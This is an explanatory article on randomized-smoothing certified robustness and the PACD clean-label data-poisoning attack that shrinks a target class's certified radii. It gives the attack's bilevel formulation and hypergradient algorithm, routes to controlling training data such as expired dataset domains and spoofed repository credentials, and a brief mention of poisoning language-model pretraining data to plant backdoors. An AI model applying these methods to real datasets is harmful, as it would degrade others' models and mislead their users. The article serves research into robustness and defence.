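# Data poisoning against certified robustness in randomized-smoothing classifiers

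## Randomized smoothing, certified radius and data poisoning

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary neural network into an image classifier whose prediction for a given image provably cannot change as long as an attacker's alteration of the pixels stays below a computed size. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the images used to train the classifier. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* that poisoning can weaken the guarantee. In their attack, Poisoning Against Certified Defenses (PACD), they altered the training images of one class too slightly for a person to notice and left the labels correct. In most of the settings they tested, training on these images reduced the average size of the guaranteed region for that class by more than 30%.

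Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial examples. Given a photograph that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually compute a change to the pixels, too small to see, that makes the network return a wrong class. Researchers have proposed many training heuristics against such changes, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. In response, researchers developed certified defences, which provide a proof for each input that no change below some size alters the prediction. Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

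### The smoothing theorem

The starting point is an ordinary neural network f, the base classifier. To classify an image x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) independently to every pixel value, run the noisy copy through f, and repeat with fresh noise many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P[f(x + δ) = c], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

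Write p_A for the probability that f returns the most likely class on noisy copies of x, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and the value grows without bound as the probability approaches 1.

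The proof is short for two classes. Suppose we know only that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and we move the input by a perturbation δ. Among all functions consistent with p_A, the probability of A drops most for the one that divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so that the perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies straight across it. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing. For that function, the probability of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

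Two earlier groups had proved looser bounds for the same construction. The 2019 bound is tight, meaning that for any perturbation larger than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. The theorem also holds for any function f, regardless of its training data or method, so poisoning can change R but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

Most implementations use a simpler formula. Since the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, substituting that value for p_B gives

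R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

The simplification is exact with two classes and conservative with more. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gap matters most when the noise splits the vote among several classes. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.20, the simple formula certifies nothing because p_A is below one half, while the two-probability formula at σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.09. The two-probability formula, however, requires bounding the probabilities of several classes at once without exceeding the overall error rate.

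At σ = 0.25, the simple formula gives these radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 |

Increasing agreement from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.19 to the radius, almost as much as increasing it from 50% to 80%. Losing less than one percentage point of agreement near 100% can therefore shrink the radius substantially. The certified regions are small in pixel terms. A radius of 0.58, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image, changes each value by less than three brightness levels.

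### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure, CERTIFY, first runs a small batch of noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments) through the base classifier to guess the most likely class. It then draws a fresh, larger batch, normally 100,000, and counts how often the base classifier returns that class. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true p_A exceeds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is 0.001. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound); otherwise it abstains.

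In the middle of the range, using the lower bound instead of the raw proportion reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies land in the same class, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989. At σ = 0.25, this gives a certified radius of 0.57, compared with 0.58 for the raw proportion of 0.99.

Using a lower bound on p_A reduces the certified radius much more when p_A is near 1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the true p_A might be slightly below 1. If each copy agrees with probability p, all 100,000 agree with probability p^100,000. The lower bound is the p at which this equals 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8. No input can therefore receive a certified radius above roughly 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, however stable the classifier is. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ.

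A higher noise level (σ) raises the maximum radius that can be certified but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.25, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. They needed σ = 1.00 to certify any images at radius 3.0. At that noise level, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and they certified only 12% of images at that radius.

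Sampling is also slow. On a 2018-generation graphics card, certifying one image took 110 seconds for ImageNet and 15 seconds for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A companion procedure, PREDICT, returns a class without a radius and needs far fewer samples, but it too abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000.

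### Average certified radius and approximate certified accuracy

CERTIFY yields one radius per image. To describe a whole test set, or one class within it, researchers summarise those radii in two ways.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean over all test points, with misclassified and abstained points counting as zero:

ACR = (1/N) Σ R(x), where R(x) = 0 if the smoothed classifier is wrong or CERTIFY abstains

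Approximate certified accuracy is the share of test points that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least a chosen value. Cohen and colleagues call it approximate because it is based on sampled estimates. Mehra and colleagues use the most lenient version, in which any radius above zero counts, and ACA refers to that version from here on. For example, if three of four test images are classified correctly with radii 0.21, 0.58 and 0.77, and the fourth is misclassified, the ACR is 0.39 and the ACA is 75%.

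ACR can change even when ACA does not. If the three correct images each lost half their radius, ACR would halve while ACA stayed at 75%. Plotting certified accuracy against radius shows both, since the area under that curve equals the ACR. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, criticize ACR for rewarding extra radius on images that were already easy, but most work on training for smoothing has reported it.

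### Three ways to train the base classifier

An ordinary network makes a poor base classifier because it is not trained on noisy images. Its predictions vary across noisy copies of an image, so p_A is low. Mehra and colleagues found an ACR close to zero for the "ship" class of CIFAR-10 when they trained a 20-layer network in the standard way, and about 0.5 when they trained the same network with noise. Their attack targets three training methods that build on training with noise.

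Gaussian augmentation, the method that Cohen and colleagues used, is the simplest. At each step it adds fresh noise η, at the same σ as in smoothing, to a training image x with label y, and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log z_y(x + η)

Here z_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss improves p_A directly, but only around the training images.

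SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, first search for a nearby image x′ on which the smoothed classifier does worst, then train on noisy copies of x′. With k noise samples η₁ … η_k, the network's weights minimise

loss = max over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r of −log[(1/k) Σ z_y(x′ + η_j)]

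Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm makes the search an attack on the smoothed classifier. Averaging the separate losses would instead search for an image that fools the base classifier despite noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. The proof of robustness still comes from smoothing, and SmoothAdv's adversarial training only supplies a base classifier with a higher p_A. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised the share of images certified at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58%.

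MACER dispenses with the search and puts the certified radius into the loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, had to get round an obstacle: the radius depends on a count of votes, and a count has no useful gradient. They replaced the votes with the network's output probabilities, averaged over k noisy copies. Write ẑ_y for the averaged probability of the correct class and ẑ_B for the highest averaged probability among the other classes. The loss is

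loss = −log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) · max{γ − ξ, 0}, where ξ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B)

The first term of MACER's loss rewards correct answers. The second applies only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right, and penalises them when their radius, σξ/2, is below a target, σγ/2. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and radius. Cutting the penalty off at the target keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without bound as a probability nears 1. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, which puts the target at 4σ, slightly more than 100,000 samples could certify. With a single noise sample and λ = 0, MACER reduces to Gaussian augmentation.

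They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network:

| Method | What it adds | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.50 | ACR, σ = 1.00 | Training hours, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | noise on training images | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.458 | 1.3 |
| SmoothAdv | noise around adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier | 0.538 | 0.709 | 0.787 | 82.9 |
| MACER | a direct penalty for small radii | 0.556 | 0.726 | 0.792 | 61.6 |

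SmoothAdv and MACER give substantially larger certified radii than plain Gaussian augmentation, but they also take substantially more computation, so a developer has some reason to stay with the plain method.

### Data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes some of the data used to train someone else's model so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The attacker does not always need to break into a system to do this. Mehra and colleagues note that an attacker can place images online for others to scrape, or contribute to a crowdsourced dataset and corrupt a share of it.

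Poisoning attacks differ in their aim. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify a few particular test inputs and leaves its other behaviour mostly normal. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy so that it is of little use. A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, in which case the model returns the class the attacker picked.

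"Clean-label" describes the method of attack, which can serve any of these aims. The attacker alters training inputs but keeps their labels correct to a human eye, so a picture of a ship still looks like a ship and is labeled "ship". Anyone checking the data for wrong labels will find none. To keep the changes invisible, the attacker limits the change to each pixel to at most ε, the perturbation budget.

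PACD is a clean-label attack that shrinks the certified radii of an entire target class, whereas earlier attacks mostly aimed to reduce accuracy. It most resembles an availability attack confined to one class, except that it degrades the robustness guarantee.

The attacker's budget limits how much each pixel of a training image can be changed before training, whereas the certified radius applies to changes to a test image, measured in ℓ2 distance, after the model is fixed. A large certified radius therefore doesn't protect a classifier from poisoning, even if the changes to the training images are far smaller than the radius.

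### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a claim that a particular trained smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input within distance R of a given input x. Because it relies on random sampling, the claim has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% with the usual settings. It does not establish whether the class is correct or how large R would have been with better training data.

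Poisoned training data can shrink the certified radius, but it cannot make a certificate false, because the theorem holds for every base classifier, including one trained on poisoned data. A false certificate, meaning a radius within which some perturbation changes the smoothed prediction, can result from unlucky sampling or a programming error. Suppose a cleanly trained model has p_A = 0.99 on a test image, and training on poisoned data lowers this to 0.80. At σ = 0.25, the radius drops from 0.58 to 0.21. Both certificates are true, but the second no longer covers perturbations of size 0.5. The smoothed classifier still gives the correct answer, so measuring ordinary accuracy would not reveal the change. Certifying clean test images would show the smaller radius, but without a cleanly trained model for comparison, it is hard to tell a poisoned class from one that was already difficult.

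Mehra and colleagues contrast PACD with an earlier test-time attack by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, who altered test images by more than the certified distance so that a certified classifier returned the wrong label with a convincing radius. The certificate is still valid for the altered image because the wrong label is stable around it, but that stability does not show that the label is correct.

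### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The main change since PACD is where the base classifier comes from. Training a network on noise takes a lot of computation and rules out the many good classifiers that already exist. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and some new coauthors instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of a pretrained classifier and treated the pair as the base classifier. The same certificate applies because denoising followed by classification is still a function of the noisy image.

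Their denoisers were custom-made and the results modest. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced these denoisers with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by reconstructing pictures from noisy versions. Their method finds the step in the model's fixed schedule of noise levels that matches the smoothing noise σ, rescales the noisy image to fit, denoises it in a single pass and feeds the result to an ordinary classifier. A single pass takes less computation than the hundreds used to generate an image. It also gave better accuracy, probably because each further pass adds noise and loses information about the original. Without any retraining, the method certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3.0 it did worse than methods that train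 on noise.

Denoised images differ slightly from the clean photographs the classifier was trained on, and much of the later work deals with that mismatch. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify images that the denoiser has hallucinated and exclude them from fine-tuning. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same problem. Heavy denoising also reduces performance outside the benchmarks. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured losses on clean images of 14–33% in classification, segmentation and retrieval, and up to 57% in depth estimation. Light denoising preserved performance but did not stop an adapted attack.

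The noise level σ is the other long-standing constraint, because a model that uses one σ for every image can do well at small radii or at large ones, but not both. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that an off-the-shelf denoised classifier on CIFAR-10 certifies 57% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0 when σ = 0.25, and 32% and 19% when σ = 1.0. They use a second smoothed model to choose σ separately for each image, and they prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method raised the average certification time from 14 to 23 seconds per image.

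Lipschitz networks are an alternative to smoothing that needs no sampling. They limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, so the radius follows from a single run and holds with certainty. Such networks used to be small and performed poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters, with certified accuracy continuing to rise as the models grew. Smoothing still has the advantage of working with any classifier. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended its certificate to safety filters that judge text and images together, where an attacker can change both at once.

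PACD predates the use of diffusion denoisers in randomized smoothing. Its victim trains a base classifier from scratch, with Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv or MACER, on a dataset that includes the attacker's images. A developer who combines a downloaded denoiser with a downloaded classifier may do no training, but then relies on training data that other people collected for both models.

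## What the attacker controls and the two-level problem it solves

Conventional poison does little to a classifier trained for randomized smoothing. To show this, Mehra and colleagues built a standard attack, which alters one class's training images so that an ordinarily trained network misclassifies that class. They targeted the "ship" class in CIFAR-10 and the digit 8 in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They then trained networks from five random starting points on the poisoned data, using both ordinary training and the three methods designed for smoothing.

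With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ships fell from 92.7% to 0.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, the same poisoned images left it at about 88%. SmoothAdv and MACER also lost little or nothing. On MNIST, the poison also hurt ordinarily trained networks most and barely affected the other three methods.

At σ = 0.25, the noise added to each pixel value is typically about eight times the largest change the attacker made on CIFAR-10, so it could plausibly drown out the poison. But the attacker had computed that poison for a victim who trains without noise, so the experiment leaves open whether training with noise also works against an attacker who plans for it. The experiment also measured accuracy, not certified radii. The PACD attack assumes a victim who trains for robustness, and it targets the certified radius.

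### What the attacker can change

The attacker acts once, before training. In the main experiments, PACD alters every training image of the target class, about a tenth of the training set, since both datasets have ten classes of roughly equal size. For CIFAR-10, that is around 4,500 of 45,000 images. PACD leaves all labels and the images of the other nine classes unchanged. The attacker has no access to the training run or the finished model, and the test images are clean.

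The perturbation budget ε, an ℓ∞ limit, is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The attacker can therefore change each pixel value by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels in a digit and up to seven in a colour photograph. Unlike an ℓ2 limit, an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.03, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.7, which is larger than any radius that smoothing at σ = 0.25 can certify.

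Mehra and colleagues also tried a much smaller attack, altering 500 bird images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. They chose the images closest to one test image and doubled the budget to 0.06. The goal was to shrink only that test image's radius, so the experiment doesn't show that altering 1% of the data is enough to damage a whole class.

### What the attacker must know

To predict how the victim's model will respond to the poison, the attacker trains a copy of it. This requires

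- the rest of the training set, because the copy learns from clean and poisoned images together
- some unaltered images of the target class that are not in the training set, on which to measure the radius (Mehra and colleagues used about 500)
- the noise level σ
- the training method and the network architecture.

The attacker does not need the victim's weights, which do not exist yet when the poison is made. Mehra called PACD a "grey box" attack for this reason in an interview for TechTalks' *Adversarial machine learning*. A white-box attacker would know everything about the model, and a black-box attacker could only observe its outputs.

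Some of these requirements are easy to meet. Anyone who has the training set can set aside 500 images of a class. Researchers mostly use σ values of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, so an attacker could prepare for the most likely one. The training method and architecture are harder to learn unless the victim publishes them or uses a standard recipe. The effect of a wrong guess depends on how well the attack transfers, which Mehra and colleagues tested separately.

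What the attacker needs also depends on the attacker's aim. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger the attacker designs before seeing any training image, with no copy of the model and no optimisation. The attacker needs to know only that the task is natural-image classification, and to have some images of the target class to carry the trigger. A backdoor attacker can succeed with this little because the trigger appears again at test time. PACD has to damage predictions on clean images that the attacker will never touch, and it does so by simulating the training.

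### Could anyone control a whole class?

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the attacker controls every training image of one class. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is much more realistic for an attacker who distributes a dataset than for one who scatters images across the web.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much text an attacker could get into a language model's training data by commenting on other people's websites. In a sample of a public web crawl, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. About 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages then survived the filters that developers use to clean their data. An attacker who tried every page would therefore reach about 0.13% of documents, the product of these three rates. Natural comments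 survived the filters at a nearly similar rate, 7.2%, which suggests that the filters removed most poisoned comments by discarding poor pages and very few by detecting the poison.

That is enough for some attacks on language models. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. For PACD, 0.13% is far less than the tenth of the data it needs, partly because the datasets used have only ten classes. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, one class makes up only about 0.1% of the images. But the attacker needs nearly all the images of one class, and poisoning images scattered thinly across the web would reach only a small part of each class.

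Buying web domains gives more control. Some large image datasets are spread over many servers, and the domains hosting them can expire and come up for sale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recounts a 2023 demonstration by the security researcher Will Pearce that a buyer of such a domain can swap altered images into its share of the dataset at any time. But the buyer gets only the images that domain hosted, and these would make up a complete class only by luck or if the dataset happened to be split by class.

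*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes insiders modifying existing datasets, and outsiders doing the same by spoofing credentials or trusted names on dataset repositories. Such an attacker, like anyone who publishes or maintains a dataset, holds the whole training set, can alter one class completely, and can keep some images back to measure the certified radius. The attacker still doesn't know the victim's σ, training method or architecture.

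Some people are willing to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a project that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' web crawlers. He also mentions software that artists use to embed disruptive changes in their own pictures. These efforts aim to spoil models generally or to stop them copying someone's work, so neither is evidence that anyone has attacked certified radii outside a laboratory.

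### The bilevel problem

An attacker who alters a test image faces a fixed network and can compute directly how each pixel affects the output. A poisoner's pixels affect the output only through training: changing the images changes the weights that the victim ends up with, and the weights determine the radius. PACD therefore solves a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

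minimise over u₁, …, uₙ: R(D_val; θ*)

subject to ‖uᵢ − xᵢ‖_∞ ≤ ε for every i, and

θ* = argmin over θ of L(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ)

Here x₁, …, xₙ are the original training images of the target class and u₁, …, uₙ are the altered versions. D_poison is the set of altered images with their original, correct labels, and D_clean is the rest of the training set. The last line is the lower level, which represents the victim. L is the victim's training loss, θ is the weights of the base classifier, and θ* is the weights that minimise L on D_clean and D_poison combined. The first line is the upper level, which represents the attacker. D_val is the set of held-out, unaltered images of the target class, and R is their average certified radius under the weights θ*.

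The conventional attack has the same structure, but its lower level uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and its upper level optimises for poor predictions on D_val instead of small radii. It fails against Gaussian augmentation because the victim minimises a different L from the one the attacker assumed.

In a deep network, θ* can be any of many sets of weights with low loss, and which one a training run reaches depends on the random starting point. The attacker can't know which one the victim will reach, so the poison has to work on networks other than the one used to compute it. Mehra and colleagues account for this when they solve the two-level problem, and they test the poison on networks trained from scratch.

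### A certified radius with a gradient

To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how R changes when the weights change slightly. The attacker cannot get this from the radius CERTIFY returns, because that radius is computed from a count of votes. Suppose the classifier labels 17 of 20 noisy copies "ship". A tiny change to the weights will almost always leave the count at 17, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally a vote flips and the count jumps to 16 or 18, and the derivative is undefined at the jump.

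Zhai and colleagues point out that sampling causes the problem. The exact p_A, averaged over infinitely many noisy copies, changes smoothly with the weights, but nobody can compute it for a deep network.

One can differentiate the votes without differentiating the network by averaging the noise vectors, weighting each by the vote it produced. The result estimates which direction in the image changes p_A fastest. Salman and colleagues considered this method for attacks on test images, but found the resulting attack quite weak and suspected that the estimate was too noisy. The method wouldn't help a poisoner much either, because it gives the derivative with respect to the image, and the bilevel problem needs the derivative with respect to the weights.

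PACD uses the same substitute as MACER, a soft smoothed classifier, which averages output probabilities instead of counting votes. The network produces a raw score s_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

z_c = exp(βs_c) / Σ exp(βs_c′), summing over all classes c′

The inverse temperature β controls how close the probabilities come to an all-or-nothing vote. If two classes have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, the leading class gets a probability of 0.55 with β = 1 and 0.96 with β = 16, the value used in PACD. As β grows without limit, this probability approaches 1 and the soft classifier turns into the ordinary smoothed classifier.

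With averages ẑ over K noisy copies in place of vote shares, the radius becomes

r(x; θ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_B))

Here y is the correct class and B is the most likely other class. r is now a smooth function of the weights. Mehra and colleagues set K to 20 copies, while CERTIFY draws 100,000.

A higher β matches the classifier the victim will deploy more closely but gives less useful derivatives. When a noisy copy has a clear winning class, a high β puts its probability so near 0 or 1 that small changes in the scores hardly move it, so most of the derivative comes from copies near a boundary between classes. Salman and colleagues warned that a high β can also make training unstable. Zhai and colleagues avoided this in MACER by using a high β only in the term for the radius.

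Zhai and colleagues also proved that r is a valid certified radius for the soft classifier when the averages are exact. With 20 copies and no confidence bound, r is a rough estimate without that guarantee, but the attack only needs lowering r to also lower the radius that the victim later certifies. Mehra and colleagues checked this by running the standard CERTIFY procedure on the retrained models, so their reported radii do not rely on the approximation.

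The upper level of the bilevel problem could use any certification method, not only randomized smoothing, as long as the method's certified radius, or a good approximation to it, is differentiable.

### Only correctly classified points count

Misclassified images count as zero in R. Once the poison has pushed a held-out ship across the boundary into "airplane", the attacker gains nothing by pushing it further, and the image no longer affects the direction of the poison's updates. In a conventional attack on accuracy, the attacker would still gain by pushing further, because cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

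Sun and colleagues criticised this feature of ACR because training methods designed to raise ACR get no signal from images with p_A below one half and tend to leave them misclassified. They found that 20–50% of CIFAR-10 images fell below this threshold after training, depending on the method and σ. A poisoner gains nothing by making these images worse, so all the effort goes into the images that the model classifies correctly.

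Among those, a small loss of agreement reduces the radius most where agreement was nearly complete. The softmax dampens this effect in the attacker's calculation, because probabilities near 1 change little when the scores change. If all noisy copies gave the same output in a two-class problem, a given change in the score gap would move the radius about half as much at a probability of 0.999 as at 0.5. So the attacker's derivatives concentrate on the most confident images much less than the radius formula alone would suggest.

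Nothing in the attacker's problem preserves accuracy, and R reaches its minimum of zero when the model misclassifies every held-out image. If a poisoned class passes an ordinary accuracy check, it does so because of where the attack stopped. An attacker who wanted to shrink radii without lowering accuracy would have to add a constraint.

### Three training methods in the lower level

To plan for a particular victim, the attacker uses that victim's training loss as L. For Gaussian augmentation, L is the cross-entropy loss on noisy images, summed over D_clean ∪ D_poison. Mehra and colleagues used a single noisy copy of each image. The attacker's copy of the model therefore trains on the poison only with noise added, as the victim's model will, and a pattern that the noise masks has no effect on θ*.

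With MACER, L also includes the penalty on small radii, so both levels of the problem involve certified radii. The victim enlarges them around the training images, including the poisoned ones, while the attacker shrinks them around clean images that the victim never trains on. For speed, Mehra and colleagues ran the attacker's MACER with only two noisy copies per image and a weight λ of 1 on the radius term. They later trained the victim's models with 16 copies per image, and with λ set to 16 on MNIST and to 12 or 4 on CIFAR-10. The poison still reduced the radii, which is some evidence that an attacker who knows the training method doesn't need its exact settings.

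SmoothAdv fits the two-level problem less neatly because its loss already contains a search for the worst nearby image x′. The attacker's problem then has three levels, in which the attacker chooses the poison, the victim chooses the weights, and an inner adversary chooses x′ for every image. Solving the inner search exactly at every step would be infeasible.

Mehra and colleagues took only two steps of projected gradient descent, which moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the allowed distance.

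Mehra and colleagues also estimated the loss in SmoothAdv's search for adversarial examples from one noisy copy per image. With one copy there are no probabilities to average, so each step is the same as a step against the base classifier under noise. Salman and colleagues included single-copy training among the settings they tried, so it is a legitimate form of SmoothAdv, though it takes the least compute. Mehra and colleagues used it both to train the victim and to make the poison, so their SmoothAdv results may not hold for a victim who trains with more copies and a longer search.

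## How the perturbations are computed

To improve the poison, a PACD attacker needs to know how changing each colour value in the training images would affect the certified radii of clean images after the victim trains on the poisoned data. Testing each value separately by changing it, retraining the network and measuring the radii again would take nearly 14 million training runs for the ship class of CIFAR-10, which has about 4,500 training images with 3,072 colour values each. The attacker can instead compute the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the training data, taken through the victim's training. A single hypergradient calculation gives the direction in which to move every value.

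### Deriving the hypergradient

Let u be the poisoned images and v the weights of the network. The attacker wants to minimise ξ(u, v), which in PACD is the average soft radius on the held-out images. The victim minimises the training loss ζ(u, v) and ends up with weights v*, which depend on u. By the chain rule,

dξ/du = ∇_uξ + (dv*/du) ∇_vξ

Here ∇_u and ∇_v are derivatives with respect to the images u and the weights v. ∇_uξ and ∇_vξ are easy to compute by backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a network. The derivative dv*/du, which measures how the trained weights shift when the images change, is hard to compute because a deep network has no formula for v*.

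The implicit function theorem gets round this. At a minimum of the training loss the slope with respect to every weight is zero, so ∇_vζ(u, v*) = 0. If the images change slightly and the victim retrains, the slope is zero again at the new minimum. The total change in the slope is therefore zero:

∇²_uvζ + (dv*/du) ∇²_vvζ = 0

Solving for dv*/du and substituting it into the chain rule gives

dξ/du = ∇_uξ − ∇²_uvζ (∇²_vvζ)⁻¹ ∇_vξ

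The Hessian ∇²_vvζ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, which describe how the loss curves. Its inverse accounts for how far the trained weights move when the data changes slightly, which is a long way where the loss is nearly flat and barely at all where it curves steeply. The mixed derivative ∇²_uvζ measures how the slope of the loss with respect to each weight changes when a pixel changes. In PACD the first term, ∇_uξ, is zero because the attacker measures the radii on held-out images, so the poison affects the radii only through the weights.

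The formula can be checked on a case with one pixel u and one weight v. Take ζ = ½(v − u)² + ½v², ξ = ½v² and u = 2. The slope of ζ in v is (v − u) + v, which is zero at v* = u/2 = 1. The Hessian is 2, the mixed derivative is −1, ∇_vξ is v* = 1 and ∇_uξ is 0, so the formula gives 0 − (−1)(½)(1) = 0.5. Substituting v* = u/2 directly into ξ gives u²/8, whose derivative, u/4, is also 0.5 at u = 2. The derivative is positive, so an attacker who wants a smaller ξ would lower u.

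### ApproxGrad

The 20-layer network that Mehra and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has roughly 270,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 73 billion entries. They solved the problem with ApproxGrad, an algorithm that never builds or inverts this matrix. Each update of the poison has five steps:

1. Take a batch of clean and poisoned images and run T₁ ordinary training steps, which move the weights v toward a minimum of ζ.
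2. Look for a vector q such that ∇²_vvζ · q = ∇_vξ. This q equals the inverse Hessian times ∇_vξ, the product that the formula needs. Start from a guess and take T₂ gradient steps that shrink the difference between the two sides.
3. Compute the approximate hypergradient p = ∇_uξ − ∇²_uvζ · q.
4. Move the poison in the direction that lowers the radius: u ← u − τp, where τ is a step size.
5. Project the result back into the budget, so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

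In the one-weight example, step 2 solves 2q = 1 to get q = 0.5, and step 3 returns 0 − (−1)(0.5) = 0.5 as before. Step 2 is practical for a real network because it needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute this product with about as much work as an ordinary gradient. Step 5 projects by clipping. If a CIFAR-10 pixel started at 0.50 and step 4 moves it to 0.56, step 5 clips it to 0.53, the largest value the budget of 0.03 allows.

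Mehra and colleagues ran the attack for 50 epochs with ten training steps and ten solver steps per update. Against SmoothAdv, they took only one training step, then recomputed the adversarial examples. Each CIFAR-10 batch had 200 training images, including 20 poisoned ships, and they measured the radius on 20 held-out ships at a time. The MNIST batches were five times as large.

This procedure is not guaranteed to find the most damaging poison. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes that its own bilevel poisoning problem is strongly NP-hard. It also notes that such problems are generally non-convex even when the victim's training problem is convex, so gradient methods may stop at a local optimum. The damage measured for PACD is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget could do.

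### Restarting the network

Since the attacker cannot predict the victim's final weights, Mehra and colleagues reset their copy of the network to new random weights after every few updates of the poison. The images keep their accumulated changes, so they have to work against a series of different networks. If the researchers had kept training the same copy, the poison might have exploited peculiarities of that copy and had little effect on other networks. They report that resetting helped the poison remain effective when a network was retrained from scratch.

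The drawback of restarting is that a freshly reset network is far from any minimum, while the derivation of the hypergradient assumes that the network has reached one.

### Assumptions that deep networks violate

The derivation is exact if the training loss is strongly convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upward in every direction at or above some fixed rate. The loss then has a single minimum, so v* is a well-defined function of u, and the Hessian is always invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this condition. Mehra and colleagues tested their solver on a logistic regression problem they had already solved by hand, and the solver's answer was close to theirs.

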